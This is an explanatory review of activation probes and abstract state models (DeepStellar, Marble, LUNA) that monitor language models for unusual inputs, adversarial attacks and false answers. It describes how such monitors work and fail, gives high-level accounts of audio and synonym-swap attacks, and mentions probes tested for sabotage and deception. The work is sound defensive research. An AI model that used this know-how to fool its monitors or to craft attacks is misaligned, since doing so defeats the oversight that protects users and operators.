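# Activation probes for detecting abnormal inputs and untruthful outputs in language models

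## Activations, abstract states and labels

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a stack of layers, and uses the last of them to choose the next word. Researchers call the intermediate lists activations. Anyone who runs the model can record them. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to build warning systems from these recordings, at first with older kinds of neural network. Some of these systems are meant to detect inputs unlike those the model normally handles. Others estimate whether an answer is true, or whether it would change if the user rephrased the question slightly.

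The two main ways of reading activations are probes and abstract models. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict one property from activations. An abstract model divides the space of activations into regions, treats each region as a single state, and records how often the network moves from one state to another. Both learn from examples, so both depend heavily on what the examples' labels describe.

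### From tokens to activations

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the resulting vector, the residual stream, as a channel that all the model's components share: each one reads from it, performs a computation, and adds the result back in. A layer contains two such components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that in "the baby slept because it was tired" the vector for "it" can pick up something from "baby". A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as a sum:

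h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector at a given layer for a given token. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) counts 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each for Llama-7B, a small open model, which makes 131,072 numbers per token. A hundred-token answer therefore involves about 13 million numbers, but the reader sees only the tokens.

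### What the output may leave out

Activations can therefore hold a lot of information that never appears in the output text. The evidence is mixed on whether they hold anything useful beyond what the text shows.

Some of the best positive evidence comes from factual questions. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) applies a probe to the activation at the end of a question, before the model has written any of its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe separates questions the model can answer from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts, with an AUROC of 0.953. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.) Using question length alone gives an AUROC of at most 0.58. The test leaves out the questions between these two groups, which are presumably harder to classify. In two larger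 Gemma models, the probe's AUROC is lower, at 0.923 and 0.890.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) compared activations with the model's own output probabilities as ways to score answers. It sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear classifier on the activations did better than every score based on output probabilities, by a relative average of 40%, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

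Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give a reason for caution in treating a probe's success as evidence of hidden knowledge. They gave a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from their premises, and asked it whether each one did. The model answered YES every time, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions at 0.964. But the gap between the YES and NO logits already ranked the conclusions at 0.887 without a probe. The model's answers were all YES because of a strong bias towards that answer, and subtracting a constant from the gap raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008.

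The two results do not quite contradict each other. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so a constant bias towards one response would cancel out and cannot explain the gap they found. Recalling a spouse or a record label is also a different task from checking an argument. But the comparison with the logits matters a great deal, because a probe that outperforms only the visible text is weaker evidence than it seems.

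*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states a more basic objection. The correctness of an answer depends on the world as well as on the model, so the model need not represent it anywhere, whereas the activations must encode the model's own decision to refuse a question. In the paper's experiments, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features such as category, which is within the noise, and they did slightly worse on obscure questions.

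### Probes

The standard probe is logistic regression. Let a be the activation vector, w a vector of weights of the same length, and b a single number. The probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · a measures how far the activation a lies along the direction of w. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the property is present.

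Training a probe means finding a good w and b while the language model stays frozen. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage, gives the usual objective, which is to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)). Here s is the raw score before squeezing, and y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. A raw score of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if the example is positive and about 3.05 if it is negative, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

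*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gives the common reason for using a simple linear probe. A more flexible classifier might reach high accuracy through a complicated boundary that corresponds to nothing identifiable in the network, whereas a linear probe succeeds only if a single direction separates the cases. Even so, a successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

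Probes also add little to the cost of running a language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every conversation with a second language model can double running costs, while a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed.

The designer still has to choose a layer. In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) argue for using the middle layers to detect harmful requests, because early layers hold only low-level features and by the late layers the response may already be settled. This roughly fits results on other targets, where the best layers for reading the last token were 39% to 64% of the way through the network in the five model variants that Goel and colleagues tested, and 50% to 69% in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*.

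Then there is the matter of tokens. A text has many and the monitor needs one verdict, so something has to pool the scores. Suppose a probe gives six successive tokens the raw scores −2, −2, 4, 4, −2, −2:

- The mean is 0, because the quiet tokens cancel the loud ones. In a long document they can drown them.
- The last token alone gives −2.
- The maximum gives 4, and one freak token is enough to trigger it.
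- A moving average, in which each new value is half the current score and half the previous average, peaks at about 2.6. It rewards a run of high scores over a single spike.

Kramár and colleagues also include attention probes in their comparison. These learn a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts. No rule for combining tokens is best in every setting. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared last-token, averaged and all-token versions of three simple classifiers on Llama-3.3-70B, and uses logistic regression on the average because it transferred best between types of truth-telling task.

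### Abstract models

Most of these pooling rules lose the order of events, but an abstract model keeps it. The idea comes from recurrent networks, an older design that updates a single vector as it processes a text. *DeepCruiser* (2018) divided the space of such vectors into a grid, and *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) grouped them into clusters. In one example with just two clusters, a whole text became a string like 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Later systems for language models use much the same method.

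The designer starts with the concrete states, which are the raw activation vectors at each step. These have too many dimensions to divide into abstract states directly, so the designer first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Wei and colleagues reduce 4,096 dimensions to between 8 and 64. Because PCA selects directions only by how much the vectors vary, it may discard the direction that separates true from false if topic or style accounts for most of the variation.

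The next step is to divide the activation space into abstract states. *PoLLMgraph* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid that cuts each of K dimensions into M equal intervals, yielding M^K cells. Three dimensions with five intervals each give 125 cells, but ten dimensions with fifteen intervals each give about 577 billion, nearly all of them empty. Clustering avoids this by placing a chosen number of groups where the data lie.

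Each text becomes a trace, the sequence of abstract states that its tokens pass through. The designer calculates the probability of moving from one state to another by dividing the number of those moves by the total number of moves out of the first state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The designer then attaches a label to each state or transition. Song and colleagues call this label "semantics" and compute it for an abstract state by averaging the labels of the concrete states it contains.

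### A worked example

Suppose PCA has reduced every activation to two numbers, and clustering has found three groups, with centres at (1, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4). Call them A, B and C. A model has written ten answers of four tokens each, and a judge has marked six as true and four as false. Assigning each activation to its nearest centre gives these traces:

- True: AABB, ABBB, AAAB, ABBA, AABC, ABBB
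- False: ACCC, ABCC, AACC, ACBC

Counting moves and visits produces the abstract model. The label here is the share of visits to a state that come from true answers.

| From | To A | To B | To C | Visits from true answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/15 = 0.33 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 3/15 = 0.20 | 11 of 16 | 0.69 |
| B | 1/10 = 0.10 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 12 of 14 | 0.86 |
| C | 0/5 = 0.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |

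Now a new answer arrives. Its four activations land at (1.2, 0.7), (2.6, 3.5), (3.3, 4.4) and (3.7, 1.4), so its trace is ACCB. The simplest score is the mean of the labels along the way: (0.69 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.86) / 4 = 0.44. The six true answers score between 0.58 and 0.81 on the same measure and the four false ones between 0.25 and 0.44. With a cut-off at 0.5, the monitor flags the new answer as probably false. (The clean separation of the first ten is no evidence that the method works, since the labels came from those same ten.)

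The mean has an obvious defect. The trace ABCC visits the same states in a different order and also scores 0.44, so the transitions have played no part. Zhu and colleagues use them by building one transition table from true answers and another from false ones, then asking which table makes the new trace more likely. In the toy case some moves never occur, and adding one to every count keeps their probabilities above zero. Every trace starts in A, so the first state favours neither side. That leaves:

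- True: 0.6 × 1/13 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.005
- False: 0.4 × 4/8 × 5/8 × 2/8 = 0.031

The leading factors are the shares of true and false answers among the ten. The chance that ACCB is true is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.031), or about 14%. The same calculation gives 34% for ABCC. The order of the states now matters, but there is little data for each transition. No true answer ever moved on from C, so both of the 1/3 terms come from the added counts alone. This problem is larger in a model with hundreds of states, which has tens of thousands of possible transitions.

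A hidden Markov model adds a second set of states that are not observed directly, and treats A, B and C as clues to them. Transition probabilities describe how the hidden state changes from step to step, and emission probabilities describe how often each hidden state produces each visible region. A standard procedure, the Baum–Welch algorithm, adjusts both sets of probabilities to make the observed traces as likely as it can. The probability of a trace is a sum over every hidden path that could have produced it. This helps when a region's meaning depends on context. For example, a visit to B might belong to a sound answer or to a confabulated one, and the neighbouring states can help to tell which.

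### What the label describes

Nothing in this machinery is specific to truth. The same states can carry quite different labels, and the label determines what the monitor detects.

A transition table built from normal inputs is enough to assess where an input came from, without a judge. A trace that follows common transitions has a high average transition probability. In the toy model, ABBB averages 0.56, while CACA, which twice includes a transition that never occurred in the normal inputs, averages 0.07. A low average suggests that the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to build the table.

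Robustness needs another label, which is how likely the output is to stay the same when the input changes slightly. One could reword each question twenty ways and record the share of rewordings that leave the answer unchanged. Detecting adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the model fail, is a different task. Song and colleagues do this with transition probabilities, just as they detect unusual inputs. Such a detector may catch an attack, but it does not measure how easily small changes to an ordinary question would change the model's answer.

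The label for truth comes from a person or another model judging the output itself, or from comparing the output with a reference answer. A hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact, gets a low label whatever its cause, so the label doesn't distinguish an honest error from a deliberate deception.

These properties can occur separately. A model may answer a question in mock-Shakespearean English truthfully, and it may repeat a popular misconception however the question is phrased. Goel and colleagues gave models multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong value planted in an earlier step. Linear probes detected the planted error with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in all five model variants, although the four without extended reasoning never hedged in their answers. The same probes performed at about chance level when predicting whether the error would make the final answer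 wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

A probe can also perform well on a task it wasn't trained for. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained one probe to predict which physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and found that a probe for plain correctness predicted this about as well (0.766, against 0.760 for the dedicated probe). Both probes may be detecting how difficult the problems are. A good score for one use is therefore weak evidence that a probe will suit another, and even a good score for the intended use may reflect a property other than the one the probe is meant to detect.

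### From scores to alarms

AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank bad outputs above good ones. Suppose three bad outputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four good ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a bad output with a good one, and the bad output has the higher score in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

A working monitor also needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. Goel and colleagues set the threshold in several ways, one of which is to use the score that 99% of clean cases fall below. This fixes the false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases that the detector flags, at about 1%. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it can mislead about any particular one. The shortcut probe in *Confidence Without Cause* has an AUROC of 0.760 but misses 71% of the problem families it should catch when the false-alarm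 rate is 10%. A simpler score, based on how uncertain the model's output probabilities are, has a lower AUROC of 0.727 but misses fewer of them (64%).

The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are bad. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are bad, and a detector catches 80% of bad outputs with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 80 of the 100 bad outputs and 198 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 29% of its 278 alarms are genuine.

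The same detector looks excellent on a balanced test. With 5,000 bad outputs and 5,000 good ones, it raises 4,000 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are genuine. Balanced tests are common, and they are useful for measures that don't depend on the proportion of bad outputs. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) uses an even split and reports two such measures, AUROC and the share of bad cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the share of alarms that are genuine depends heavily on that proportion. If only one output in a thousand is bad, the detector raises about 200 false alarms for every 8 true ones. Even if 1% of outputs were bad, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.8%, while still catching the same share of bad outputs, before half of its alarms were genuine.

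## Recurrent networks: DeepStellar and Marble

The recurrent networks on which researchers first built abstract models take in one slice of audio or one word at a time and update a single memory vector. At every step the network applies the same function:

(s(i+1), y(i)) = f(s(i), x(i))

Here x(i) is the current piece of input, s(i) and s(i+1) are the memory before and after the network processes it, and y(i) is the output at that step. Everything the network carries forward from earlier input must be in s, so the sequence of memory vectors makes a natural trace.

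The same six researchers built two systems on such traces. DeepStellar (2019) detects inputs that an attacker has altered. Marble (2020) estimates, for any input, how easily a small change to it would change the output.

### Comparing traces in DeepStellar

In *DeepStellar*, Du, Xie and colleagues ran each trained network over its training data and recorded the memory vectors. They kept two, three or six principal components and divided each into 5 to 80 equal intervals. They preferred this grid to clustering because it takes little computation on very large sets of vectors and is easy to make finer or coarser. For their larger speech network, the coarsest grid had 26 occupied cells and the finest had 15.8 million.

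To compare two inputs x and y, DeepStellar lists the cells that each trace visits (S) and the moves between cells that each trace makes (T). It then measures how much the lists overlap:

state similarity = |S(x) ∩ S(y)| / |S(x) ∪ S(y)|

transition similarity = |T(x) ∩ T(y)| / |T(x) ∪ T(y)|

Each score is the number of distinct items that both traces share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, the traces ABBB and AABC visit the states {A, B} and {A, B, C}, so their state similarity is 2/3. Their transitions are {AB, BB} and {AA, AB, BC}, which share one item out of four, so their transition similarity is 1/4. In a real case, recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" scored 0.71 for states and 0.64 for transitions, on a grid with three components and five intervals. Their traces visibly separate only in the later parts,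 where the words differ.

DeepStellar builds a Markov chain, but neither formula uses its transition probabilities. A transition that occurs once in the training data therefore counts as much as one that occurs a million times.

### Detecting altered inputs

To compute a similarity score for speech, Du and colleagues compare a recording with a synthetic version, in which a text-to-speech program reads the network's own transcript aloud. If nobody has tampered with the recording, the synthetic voice speaks the same words, and the two traces should overlap heavily. An attacked recording sounds to a person like one sentence, but the network transcribes it as another, such as a command. The synthetic voice then speaks the command, and the two traces overlap less.

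For images of handwritten digits, the references are 50 training images of the digit the network predicts. DeepStellar averages the input's similarity to its references, and a linear classifier trained on clean and attacked examples learns the threshold that separates the two.

The speech attacks took about 12 days to compute on four graphics processors. They altered 100 recordings so that the network transcribed each one as each of 11 commands. The classifier trained on eight of the commands and was tested on the other three, with 300 attacked recordings and 300 clean ones. The test commands were therefore new to the classifier, but the 100 underlying recordings were not. The image test was larger, with about 2,700 clean and 2,700 attacked digits for each of three standard attacks (FGSM, BIM and DeepFool), which make small computed changes to the pixels.

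The best AUROC for speech was 0.89. For images, it was 0.97 against FGSM and 0.93 against each of the other two attacks. The paper's introduction presents 89% and 97% as the share of attacks detected, but AUROC doesn't measure that share.

These are also the best results from 13 grids and two similarity measures. On speech, 13 of the 26 combinations scored within half a percentage point of 50%, the score expected from guessing. Most of these failures came from fine grids, probably because two recordings rarely share a cell when there are millions of cells. The choice of combination mattered less on images, where scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.97. The paper tests no other detector on the same data, so it is hard to say how much the abstract model improves on a simpler method.

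A grid that suits one purpose may not suit another either. Du and colleagues also made 10,000 slightly altered variants of clean recordings and checked whether a drop in trace similarity went with a change in the transcript. For the speech network they later attacked, the link was strongest with six components and ten intervals (a rank correlation of −0.54). The same grid reached only 0.76 at detecting attacks, and the best detector used three components.

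The cells can also guide testing. A tester can make random changes to images, keep the variants that reach cells no earlier test has visited, and change those again. In six hours, this produced 87,596 misclassified images for one digit-recognition network, compared with 2,219 from unguided random changes. The gap was much smaller for another, at 69,777 compared with 19,738. Selecting variants for new transitions covered more of the abstract model than selecting them for new states, but found only about half as many errors.

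*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* uses the abstract model's probabilities to detect attacks on text without reference samples. The method follows a review through the abstract model, then computes the probability of ending at each verdict from the last state it reaches. For one film review, these probabilities were 0.846 for positive and 0.154 for negative, a ratio of 5.5 in favour of the network's verdict. Attackers usually change a text just enough to flip the verdict, so an attacked text should give a ratio closer to 1.

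On 1,000 original reviews and 1,000 altered ones, the best AUROC was about 0.85 for short reviews and 0.93 for longer ones. With only two clusters, AUROC fell as low as 0.57. It showed no clear relation to how faithfully the abstract model reproduced the network's verdicts, which is odd if the model works by capturing what the network does. The experiment also lacks an obvious comparison with the network's own confidence in its verdict, which should drop near the boundary too.

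### Does the machine belong to the network or the observer?

This dependence on the partition is an old concern. In the early 1990s, several groups tried to extract finite-state machines from trained recurrent networks. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extraction methods could return machines that the networks did not actually implement.

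In a finite-state machine, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Two memory vectors can lie very close together and still lead to different outputs for some future input. Kolen ran a network with three memory units and fixed weights from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two possible outputs. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region the network can reach.

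A finer grid only postpones the problem. Sooner or later the points in one cell go to different cells, and the extracted model shows a state with several possible successors, as if the network had rolled a die. The network is entirely deterministic. Some of the probability in a Markov chain built this way is therefore a measure of what the grid has discarded. (The rest comes from differences in the input, which a plain Markov chain also ignores.)

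The other half of the argument concerns how the observer divides the space. Suppose an observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, writes "r" if the dot is to the right of a line through the centre and "l" if it is to the left. Each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of the same length, give or take one, and wheels at different speeds give runs of different lengths. A grammar for all these sequences must match two counts, which requires a type called context-free. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions, the grammar must match three counts, which requires a more powerful type called context-sensitive. Kolen concluded that "the researcher's bias" determines what kind of machine a continuous system appears to be.

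The best reply is a theorem from Casey (1996), *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, which proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its memory space to mirror the smallest machine that can perform it. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, if the network performs the computation robustly, the space contains separate closed regions, one for each state of the machine. The regions are then a property of the network, and a fine enough grid will reveal them. A corollary states that a network with noise in its memory can perform only finite-state computations, if it performs algorithmic ones at all. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof*, repaired a flaw in the corollary's original proof.

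The dispute is then about whether a given network meets the theorem's condition. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, found a way to check this by extracting a machine at two grid resolutions, 200 × 200 and 500 × 500. As the grid gets finer, the number of states should level off if the network implements a finite machine and keep growing if it doesn't.

They tried this on small networks with two memory units, trained on seven sets of binary strings. Each set followed a simple rule that a machine with at most five states can apply. All seven networks learned to sort their training strings, but three showed no sign of a finite machine after 10,000 rounds of training. For one of these, the extracted machine grew from 341 states to 881, though three would have been enough.

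A very small change in weights can separate the two kinds of network. One network was trained to accept strings without three zeros in a row. After 371 rounds of training, it sorted its training strings correctly, but the machine extracted from it had up to 2,564 states. One round later, the weights had moved by only 0.004, and the extraction gave exactly the right four-state machine. Correct outputs on the training data are therefore poor evidence that the neat machine exists.

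Later experiments were more encouraging, though on a narrower question. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) addressed Kolen's objection directly and found extraction "very insensitive" to the initial conditions of the hidden layer. This suggests that the memory vector's starting value has little effect on extraction, but it is weaker evidence about whether nearby vectors drift apart later.

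Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, also extracted stable machines from some network designs, then used the machines to check the networks' answers. When someone edits a string slightly, the machine shows whether the correct answer should change, and so whether the network has made a mistake. Only a few of the designs they tested were robust. Their networks, like those of Blair and Pollack, learned artificial languages for which a correct finite machine is known to exist, whereas nobody has such a machine for film reviews.

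Another response is to divide the space differently. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extract states by dividing the network's functional behaviour, without regard to its layout or weights. This is closer to the definition of a state that Kolen insisted on.

A monitor can work without recovering the network's true state machine, as long as its regions predict something useful. Kolen's objection then becomes the practical question of how to choose the regions. DeepStellar offers no principled method beyond trying 13 grids, and Marble's method is better.

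### Pointwise robustness in Marble

Du, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Marble*, first define the quantity they want to predict. Choose one position i in a text and a rule μ(x, x′) that gives the probability of replacing the word x with x′. The k-step pointwise robustness at that position is the total probability of the replacements that leave the output k steps later unchanged:

γ(k) = Σ μ(x(i), x′), summed over every x′ for which the output at step i + k stays the same

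Setting k = 0 measures the output immediately after the changed word, while k = 3 measures it three words later, when the effect of the change may have shrunk or grown.

Their example is a classifier that labels a film review after each word, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The review is "i really like that movie", and the rule replaces "that" with "the", "that" or "this", each with probability 1/3. The output after the replaced word is 1 for "that" and "this", and 0 for "the". Two of the three replacements keep the original output, so the 0-step robustness is 2/3.

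One of those replacements is the word itself, which changes nothing, so the score here could not have been lower than 1/3. This minimum depends on how many synonyms a word has, so scores for different words are a little hard to compare.

A classifier that labels every review positive would get a robustness score of 1 on every input, no matter how many of its labels were wrong. The score also doesn't reveal tampering, which DeepStellar is designed to detect. A genuine review with mixed feelings may have low robustness, and an attacker who pushes a text well past the decision boundary may produce an input that the classifier misclassifies with high robustness.

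The definition also needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same. This is trivial for a classifier. For a steering angle, Du and colleagues suggest grouping nearby values. Free text from a language model would need a more elaborate rule, since two answers can differ in every word and still agree.

### Attaching the labels and splitting the states

One can measure robustness directly by making many replacements and running the network on each. Doing this for every word of every input takes too long while a system is in use, so Marble measures robustness in advance and stores the results in an abstract model.

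Marble uses a Markov decision process rather than a plain Markov chain because the effect of changing a word depends on the word as well as the state. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend on both the current state and the current input. To keep the table small, Marble groups words with very similar vectors, which gave 3,572 groups of synonyms. It then labels each pair of an abstract state and a word group with how often each output appears when the word is replaced, averaged over the concrete states recorded for that pair.

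In the film-review example, one abstract state contains three concrete states in which the network is about to read "the", "that" or "this". Testing each one directly gives these probabilities for the outputs 0 and 1:

- (1/3, 2/3)
- (1/3, 2/3)
- (2/3, 1/3)

The label is their average, (4/9, 5/9), which describes none of them well. Marble measures the error as the mean squared distance between the label and the three direct results. The two identical states each contribute 2/81 and the other contributes 8/81, so the mean is 4/81, or about 0.049. This exceeds the example's limit of 1/27, or about 0.037, so the state has to be split.

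To make the split, a clustering algorithm first sorts the concrete states into two groups by their robustness. In this example, the two matching states form one group and the remaining state forms the other. A classifier then finds a boundary between the groups in the space of memory vectors, so that Marble can assign new vectors to a group. After the split, the labels are (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), and the error is zero.

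Marble starts with one abstract state that covers everything and keeps splitting until every error is below the chosen limit. Du and colleagues prove that a split never increases the overall error on the data used to build the model. Splitting this way answers much of Kolen's complaint, because direct tests of the network set the boundaries between regions. The regions still depend on one chosen property and one rule for replacing words, and Du and colleagues don't claim that they are more general.

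For k above 0, Marble follows every path of k steps through the abstract model, multiplies the probability of each path by the label at its end, and adds up the results. Suppose the next word is "movie". From the original abstract state, the model moves to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3. In both states "movie" always gives the output 1, so the 1-step estimate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 1. Changing "that" can briefly change the output, but the output at the end of the sentence stays the same.

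### How well the estimates hold up

The tests covered six recurrent text classifiers, one LSTM and one GRU for each of three text datasets. The abstract-model figures below are averages for the LSTM classifiers.

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy (LSTM, GRU) | Abstract states | Transitions in new texts missing from the model | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles by topic | 9 words | 83.3%, 83.0% | 823 | 39.9% | 0.03 s |
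| Toxic comments | 55 words | 92.7%, 93.1% | 2,211 | 11.1% | 0.24 s |
| Film reviews | 256 words | 90.7%, 90.9% | 8,460 | 21.3% | 1.07 s |

The guided splits do help, since a baseline that split states at random produced models with about three to six times as many states and more missing transitions. But even Marble's model had no record of two in five of the transitions in new titles, which is a serious gap for a method that relies on looking up transitions.

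Du and colleagues mainly compare Marble with POPQORN, which they call the only earlier work on verifying the robustness of recurrent networks. On the titles, POPQORN took 52.8 minutes per input and Marble took 0.03 seconds, making Marble about 100,000 times faster. But POPQORN computes a guaranteed lower limit on the size of change that can alter the output, while Marble gives a statistical estimate with no guarantee. Marble's figure also leaves out the time spent building the model, which averaged about a minute and a half of splitting for the titles and 40 minutes for the film reviews. A fairer comparison would be with direct testing using a modest number of replacements, which the paper doesn't time. The timings also cover only k = 0, and the paper leaves the effect of larger k for future work.

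On new texts, Marble's mean squared error against direct testing was between 0.01 and 0.07. For the toxic comments it was 0.01, which for two classes means a typical error of roughly seven percentage points. Random splitting did about as well on these comments, with an error of 0.01 to 0.02. Few replacements change how these comments are classified, so a table that rated nearly every word as robust would also have a small error.

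The attack test is more informative. For each text, Du and colleagues replaced the word that Marble rated least robust with a random synonym and checked whether the prediction changed. They did the same with the word rated most robust and with a randomly chosen word, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

| Texts and method | Least robust word | Random word | Most robust word |
|---|---|---|---|
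| News titles, Marble | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| News titles, POPQORN | 14.9% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Toxic comments, Marble | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Film reviews, Marble | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Marble's ratings help predict which words are vulnerable to attack. Attacks on the word it rated least robust succeeded three to five times as often as attacks on the word it rated most robust, on all three sets of texts. The evidence that Marble outperforms POPQORN is weaker, because the comparison covers only the 42 titles that POPQORN finished within the time limit. The paper warns that the difference may not be statistically significant.

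However, the test only ranks words within a single text. Du and colleagues have in mind a system that falls back on a human or a second model when an output looks fragile, and that system has to rank whole texts against each other. A review could contain one word that is fragile compared with the rest of the review and still be far less fragile overall than another review. Testing whether the scores can rank texts would require scoring a large set of them, attacking them all in the same way, and checking whether the predictions that changed were mostly on the texts with low scores.

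## LUNA: one abstract model for three uses

DeepStellar and Marble could treat one memory vector as the state of the whole network. Transformers, the design behind current language models, can attend to the activations of every earlier token, so the latest activation may not contain everything that affects the next one. A Markov chain of these activations therefore leaves out more than a Markov chain of memory vectors does.

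Song and colleagues built LUNA to find out whether such a chain is still useful. In the 2023 version, they tested one language model, Alpaca-7B, on three tasks: recognising film reviews in an unusual style, texts that an attack program had altered, and false answers. The 2024 journal version added two models and four programming tasks. LUNA follows the same steps for every task but builds a separate abstract model from each task's data.

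### The 180 configurations

LUNA compresses the activations with PCA, groups them into abstract states, and counts the moves between states. The designer has several options at each step.

LUNA can group activations with a grid or with one of two clustering methods. K-means puts each activation in the group whose centre is nearest. A Gaussian mixture model treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud with its own width, and puts each activation in the cloud most likely to have produced it. An activation can belong to a wide cloud even if the centre of a narrow one is closer.

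When LUNA uses a grid, it can also join activations from successive steps before it assigns states. With a window of two steps, it treats the first and second activations as one item, the second and third as the next, and so on. Each abstract state then contains a little of the history that a Markov chain would otherwise ignore.

The last choice is between a plain Markov chain and a hidden Markov model, which LUNA fits on top of the abstract states. Together the options give 180 configurations:

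| Grouping | Model | PCA components | Size | Other options | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Markov chain | 3, 5 or 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per component | Window of 1, 2 or 3 steps | 27 |
| Grid | Hidden Markov | 3, 5 or 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per component | Same windows; 100, 200 or 400 hidden states | 81 |
| Clusters | Markov chain | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 200, 400 or 600 clusters | K-means or Gaussian mixture | 18 |
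| Clusters | Hidden Markov | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 200, 400 or 600 clusters | Same methods; 100, 200 or 400 hidden states | 54 |

Three quarters of these configurations use hidden Markov models, but none of these ranked in the top five on any task. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because a hidden Markov model abstracts twice, learning its hidden states from states that are already abstract. The problem may lie in how LUNA uses these models, because Zhu and colleagues got better results from hidden Markov models than from plain Markov chains.

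The grids keep at most ten PCA components and the clusters keep at least 512, so comparing the two also compares heavy compression with light compression. A follow-up experiment that varied the number of components from one to the full size of the activation suggests that the compression matters little. AUROC was low with a single component and showed no clear trend from ten upwards.

Ten components may still leave out useful information from an activation. Clustering, like PCA, mostly follows the directions along which activations vary most. If activations vary only slightly along a direction that separates true answers from false ones, that direction would barely affect the clusters, even if LUNA kept it. A probe can find such a direction because it learns from the labels, whereas LUNA adds labels only after it has fixed the states.

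### Labels on states and labels on moves

To detect false answers, LUNA labels a state with a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is true, averaged over the activations in that state.

The verdict covers a whole answer, so it is an imprecise label for a single token. If a model writes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the activations for "the Great Wall is" get the same low label as those for the false part. Averaging over many answers removes some of this noise. States that occur equally often in true and false answers end up with middling labels, and those that occur mostly in false answers end up with low ones.

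To detect unusual or altered inputs, LUNA labels each transition between states with its probability in normal inputs. The designer therefore has to decide which texts count as normal.

The two input tasks use the same label, so they are the same test on different data. An alarm shows that the activations took an unfamiliar path, but not whether the cause was an attack or Elizabethan English in the input.

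Song and colleagues use LUNA to detect attacks, so that the system can reject a suspicious input, rather than to measure robustness as Marble did. They also considered training models to resist attacks and certifying that they do, but judged that both would take too many resources for large language models.

### Three examples

The paper's example of a hallucination is an answer about water vapour. LUNA gives the answer a score of 0.04, close to the bottom of the scale, so a monitor would flag it at almost any threshold. However, the state labels shown for this answer average 0.13.

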